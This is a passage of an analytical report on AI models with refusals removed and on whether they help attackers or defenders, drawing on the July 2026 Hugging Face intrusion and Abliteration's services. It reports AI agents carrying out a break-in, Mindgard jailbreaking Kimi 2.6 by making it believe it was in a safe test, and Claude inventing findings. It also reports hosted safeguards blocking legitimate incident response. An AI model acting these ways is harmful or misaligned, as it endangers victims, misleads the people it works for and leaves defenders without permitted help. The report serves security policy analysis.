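The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't belong in this group. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models carried it out during a test for which the company had reduced their safeguards.

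Security companies' warnings about stripped models go much further than the documented cases. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the best AI ability is now "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He later called stripped models "certainly problematic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Stokel-Walker also reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyber attacks. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a stripped version.

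These statements are mostly about the availability of models, which is well established. Kurtz also exaggerates somewhat, since open-weight models still trail the best hosted ones by months. Neither man identifies an attack that used a stripped model, and both run companies that sell protection against such attacks.

Mindgard has also shown the danger in a model with unaltered weights. Its researchers changed the instructions of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and convinced it that it was running in a safe test environment. Over a week, they got it to produce material on cyber attacks, bombs and chemical weapons. The result supports the general worry about open-weight models, but it weakens the case that attackers need to remove their refusals.

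### How much the missing cases tell us

Companies that host AI models publish most of the detailed cases, and each sees mainly how its own models are used. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it could see only how Claude was used, though it believed attackers were probably using other leading models in the same way. Google sees more because its researchers also use investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant, which companies hire after a break-in. Even so, investigators can see what an attacker did on a victim's network, but they usually can't tell which model, if any, suggested it.

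Private use is hard to trace for technical reasons too. De Gregorio points out that someone running an open-weight model can avoid logging its activity and disable any hidden watermarks its developer built into the output.

An example with invented numbers shows how much uneven disclosure could distort the record of known attacks. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks in a year, 800 with hosted models and 200 with models stripped of refusals. If one in ten hosted cases becomes public but only one in 200 stripped cases does, the public would hear of about 80 hosted cases and one stripped case. Hosted models would make up 99 percent of known cases but 80 percent of all cases. There would also be a 37 percent chance that no stripped case became public.

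The lack of public cases does count against very widespread use. If attackers used stripped models in 800 of the 1,000 attacks, the chance of no public case would fall to about 2 percent. But that assumes one private case in 200 comes to light, which is a guess. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be 45 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that attackers rarely use stripped models, and only slightly better evidence that they don't use them most of the time.

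Private use of open-weight models with their refusals intact is also hard to detect, so the known cases can't show whether attackers who run models privately prefer these or models with refusals removed. Members of the criminal forums that Bitsight followed do remove refusals from models themselves. This suggests that some attackers think it worth the trouble, but it doesn't show what they then did with the models.

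### What could reveal a stripped model

The best evidence would be the model's files. After the November intrusion, Prime Intellect examined the disks and memory of every machine involved, found the substituted weights and tested them. Police could do the same with an attacker's seized computer or rented server. So could a company that finds a model that intruders installed on its cloud servers. Criminal and state-linked groups have already installed models this way.

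Malware that calls a model has to contain the model's name or address, which is how investigators knew which model LameHug used. If a future sample contained the name of a Hugging Face model with its refusals removed, investigators would know that its author had chosen that kind of model. A leak from a service that sells access to such models could show what customers asked for, just as the WormGPT breach exposed who WormGPT's customers were.

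Hosted providers sometimes see signs that attackers also use other models. In Anthropic's account, the French-speaking activist's agents checked findings from several AI models, so part of the work had happened elsewhere. If a user is refused and returns the next day with the finished code, another model or person may have written it. The code alone is weak evidence of which kind of model was used, because a hosted model, an intact open model or an open model with its refusals removed could each have produced it.

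Even a confirmed attack using a model with its refusals removed would not show that removing them helped the attacker, unless investigators also recovered the attacker's requests. They could then give the same requests to the original model and see how many it refused. Cisco's Talos researchers have already collected attackers' prompts to hosted tools from the attackers' own machines, so such evidence can be obtained.

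## Do defenders gain from models without refusals?

The net effect of removing refusals also depends on how much it helps defenders. People who protect networks have to read malicious code, test exploits and imitate intruders, and hosted models sometimes refuse to help with that work. A model that never refuses could help both defenders and attackers. But an open-weight model may already do this work without having its refusals removed.

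### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and spread through several of them over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, staff gave the full log of more than 17,000 recorded events to their own AI agents. These agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

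Hugging Face staff had first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the intruder's data and the stolen credentials never left the company.

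Hugging Face almost certainly used the unmodified GLM-5.2. It identifies the model as "zai-org/GLM-5.2", the label of the developer's own release, and mentions no changes. It also had little reason to modify the model, because GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's exploit tests, and reading the log of someone else's attack is a milder request than writing an exploit.

Removing Claude's trained refusals probably would not have solved the original problem either, because Anthropic does most of its blocking with filters outside the model. Hugging Face got past the block by using a model with no provider in between. *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, similarly attributes the Chinese model's advantage to control rather than performance. The case is therefore good evidence that open weights help defenders, but almost no evidence that removing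 refusals helps them.

Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, so it has an interest in drawing this lesson. But OpenAI, whose models had carried out the intrusion, confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It doesn't report how many mistakes GLM-5.2 made, which would be useful to know because Claude invented findings while working for the espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025.

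### A company that sells stripped models to defenders

Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup named after a technique for removing refusals, owns the browser service that SC Media described in September. In August it released a version of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed, for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company released a second model, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 23 October and advertised it to "product owners and defenders".

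The company argues that defenders have to reproduce what attackers do. Its co-founder, Devon, said that modelling bad actors lets defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media. The company's sales page, *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse*, lists the intended uses: recreating known flaws to check that a patch works, analysing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, investigating incidents and preparing material for authorised attack exercises. The company claims that safety-trained models refuse all work of this kind.

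That claim is wrong for much of the list. Hosted models help everyone with some of this work and verified defenders with more of it. Open-weight models that haven't had their refusals removed rarely refuse even exploit development when the request states no malicious purpose.

Some defensive work needs openly malicious material. A company that trains software to recognise phishing or harassment needs thousands of examples, and an intact model may refuse to write them. Abliteration's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, offers to generate such datasets. A team testing what an attacker could do with a stripped model also has to use one, or something very similar. Refusal removal therefore helps defenders with the same requests as attackers, those that sound harmful even when the person asking is honest.

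Defenders can get past a refusal more easily than attackers, though, because they can explain what they are doing and don't mind leaving a record. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 showed that an attacker can give the same explanation, but being able to explain honestly still reduces what a defender gains from a model without refusals.

Abliteration also claims its method leaves the original model's reasoning, coding and agent skills unchanged, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. This is plausible if the refusals are removed carefully, since the before-and-after studies mostly found small losses. But some methods do much more damage, so a buyer would want to see test results.

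### Who checks the customers?

Abliteration's written terms are similar to those a hosted provider would require. Its page *Developer-Controlled Security AI* limits security work to authorised testing and research and requires explicit written permission for any target. The company says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts.

One startup that offers models without refusals has few ways to enforce rules against abuse. Famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company requires no standard identity check and argues that such checks are poor at separating legitimate from abusive use. The company also advertises on its home page that it keeps no requests or answers by default. An operator would find it hard to investigate abuse without knowing who its customers are or what they asked.

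A bank could set its own moderation rules to stop employees from misusing the model. Such rules don't stop a customer who is an attacker, because customers write their own rules.

An Abliteration spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company can evidently keep a restriction when it wants to, and it has chosen not to keep one on malware. Wright reports that TechCrunch got Abliteration's AI to write code for stealing passwords saved in a browser, though he doesn't mention anyone running the code.

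Critics have focused on the lack of control. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared models stripped of refusals to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm, according to SC Media. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a grey market in unrestricted copies of well-known models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, objected that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Gizmodo reports that the US government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open models and that no federal policy requires developers to include particular safeguards. A July article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, discusses obligations that would extend to inference providers, the companies that run models for others, and so would presumably cover Abliteration.

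None of these critics measured how much the service adds to what people could already download. A criminal group with a competent programmer and rented servers could remove GLM-5.3's refusals on its own, so an identity check at one company would hardly affect it. The service matters more to beginners who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model. An identity check would deter some of them, even if determined criminals passed it with false papers. It would be little trouble for an honest security firm, so the company's argument that checks sort people badly is a weak reason for having none.

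### Training a model for the job

Some security firms told TechCrunch that models with refusals removed are useful for advanced attack exercises. Others prefer to train an existing model further for the task, according to SC Media. Research is limited, but in Isaac and Gervais' experiment, further training improved small models' defensive work far more than removing refusals did.

Training also suits a firm that is responsible for how its staff use a model, because the trained models in that experiment still refused most unauthorised requests.

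But training takes examples of good work and someone who knows how to do it, which a two-person security team may not have. It also has to happen well before an emergency. A service that works within minutes of signing up is attractive to such a team, even if it has other faults.

### Open models compared with verified access

Supporters of open models for defence argue that attackers ignore usage policies, while defenders who depend on hosted models must follow them. Forrester, a consultancy, pointed out that in the July incident the attacking side had reduced safeguards and the defending side had strict ones. The usual reply is that providers can verify defenders and lift the restrictions for them without giving attackers the same tools. Open models and verified access differ in how soon a defender can use them, where the data goes and who qualifies.

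| Option | In an emergency | Where the data goes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, unverified | Ready at once, but filters may block attack material | To the provider | Almost anyone |
| Hosted model, verified | Ready if the defender applied beforehand | To the provider, which may keep records | People and organisations the provider approves |
| Intact open-weight model, run privately | Ready if the defender has set it up | Stays with the defender | Anyone with the hardware, attackers included |
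| Stripped open-weight model, run privately | Same | Same | Same |
| Stripped model sold as a service | Ready at once | To the operator, which says it keeps nothing by default | Anyone who signs up |

Defenders can respond faster if they arrange access to a model before an attack. The intruder in July spread through Hugging Face's systems in a weekend, so even if Anthropic had approved an application for verified access within its two-day target, the approval might have come too late. Using a private model is no quicker for a company that has to set one up from scratch. Hugging Face could switch to GLM-5.2 mid-investigation partly because running models is its business, and even so, according to Forrester, its staff had to make decisions about suppliers and governance during the incident. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a model before they need it, and that advice applies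 equally to verified access.

Verification might not have solved Hugging Face's problem. In Anthropic's test, its filters still blocked most attempts at multi-stage attacks by users with Defense Access. A filter may treat a log containing thousands of real attack commands in much the same way. Nobody has published a test of verified hosted models on incident logs. Such a test would be better evidence than either side's arguments.

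Confidentiality is the strongest point in favour of private models. Logs from an intrusion may contain customers' data, passwords and details of weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed yet, and even with verified access, those logs still go to the provider. Replacing the stolen passwords, as Hugging Face did, makes them matter less, but the rest stays sensitive. The provider may also be involved in the attack. When Hugging Face began its analysis, it did not know that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, and a victim in that position could easily send the evidence to the company responsible.

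A privately run model offers this protection even with its refusals intact, and Hugging Face got both answers and secrecy from such a model. Abliteration's service doesn't offer that protection, because the company runs its version of GLM-5.3 itself and doesn't let users download the weights. Defenders who use the service get a model that won't refuse, but they have to trust a young company's promise not to keep the logs.

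Verified access gives defenders more capable models than the open ones. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built more than four times as many complete exploits as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. A defender looking for flaws in widely used software gives up a lot of ability by choosing the open model, whether or not its refusals have been removed. Vetted users can also help people without access, since everyone can install the patch for a flaw that one team has found.

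Wright reports that in October researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and that businesses and governments took sites offline while they installed the fix. OpenAI then announced a global effort to look for similar flaws. Website owners that week needed the patch and at most a way to check that it worked, while attackers needed a working exploit. A model with its refusals removed would probably have helped attackers more than website owners, though an intact model might well have written the same exploit if the request did not mention a crime.

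Investigating an intrusion is different because each victim has its own logs and secrets, so nobody else can do the work for the victim by publishing a patch. Private open-weight models suit this work well, while verified hosted models are better for searching shared software for flaws.

Some defenders can't get verified access, or do work that it doesn't cover. Freelance testers and others whom Anthropic won't approve can still develop exploits with an intact open-weight model, so they have a less capable model but don't need one with its refusals removed. Ransomware is a harder case. Anthropic won't help even approved testers write it, and a company may want a realistic sample to test whether its backups would survive. A stripped model might write one in a single request. But PromptLock's makers built their prototype with an intact model, so a competent team can do this kind of research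 without removing refusals.
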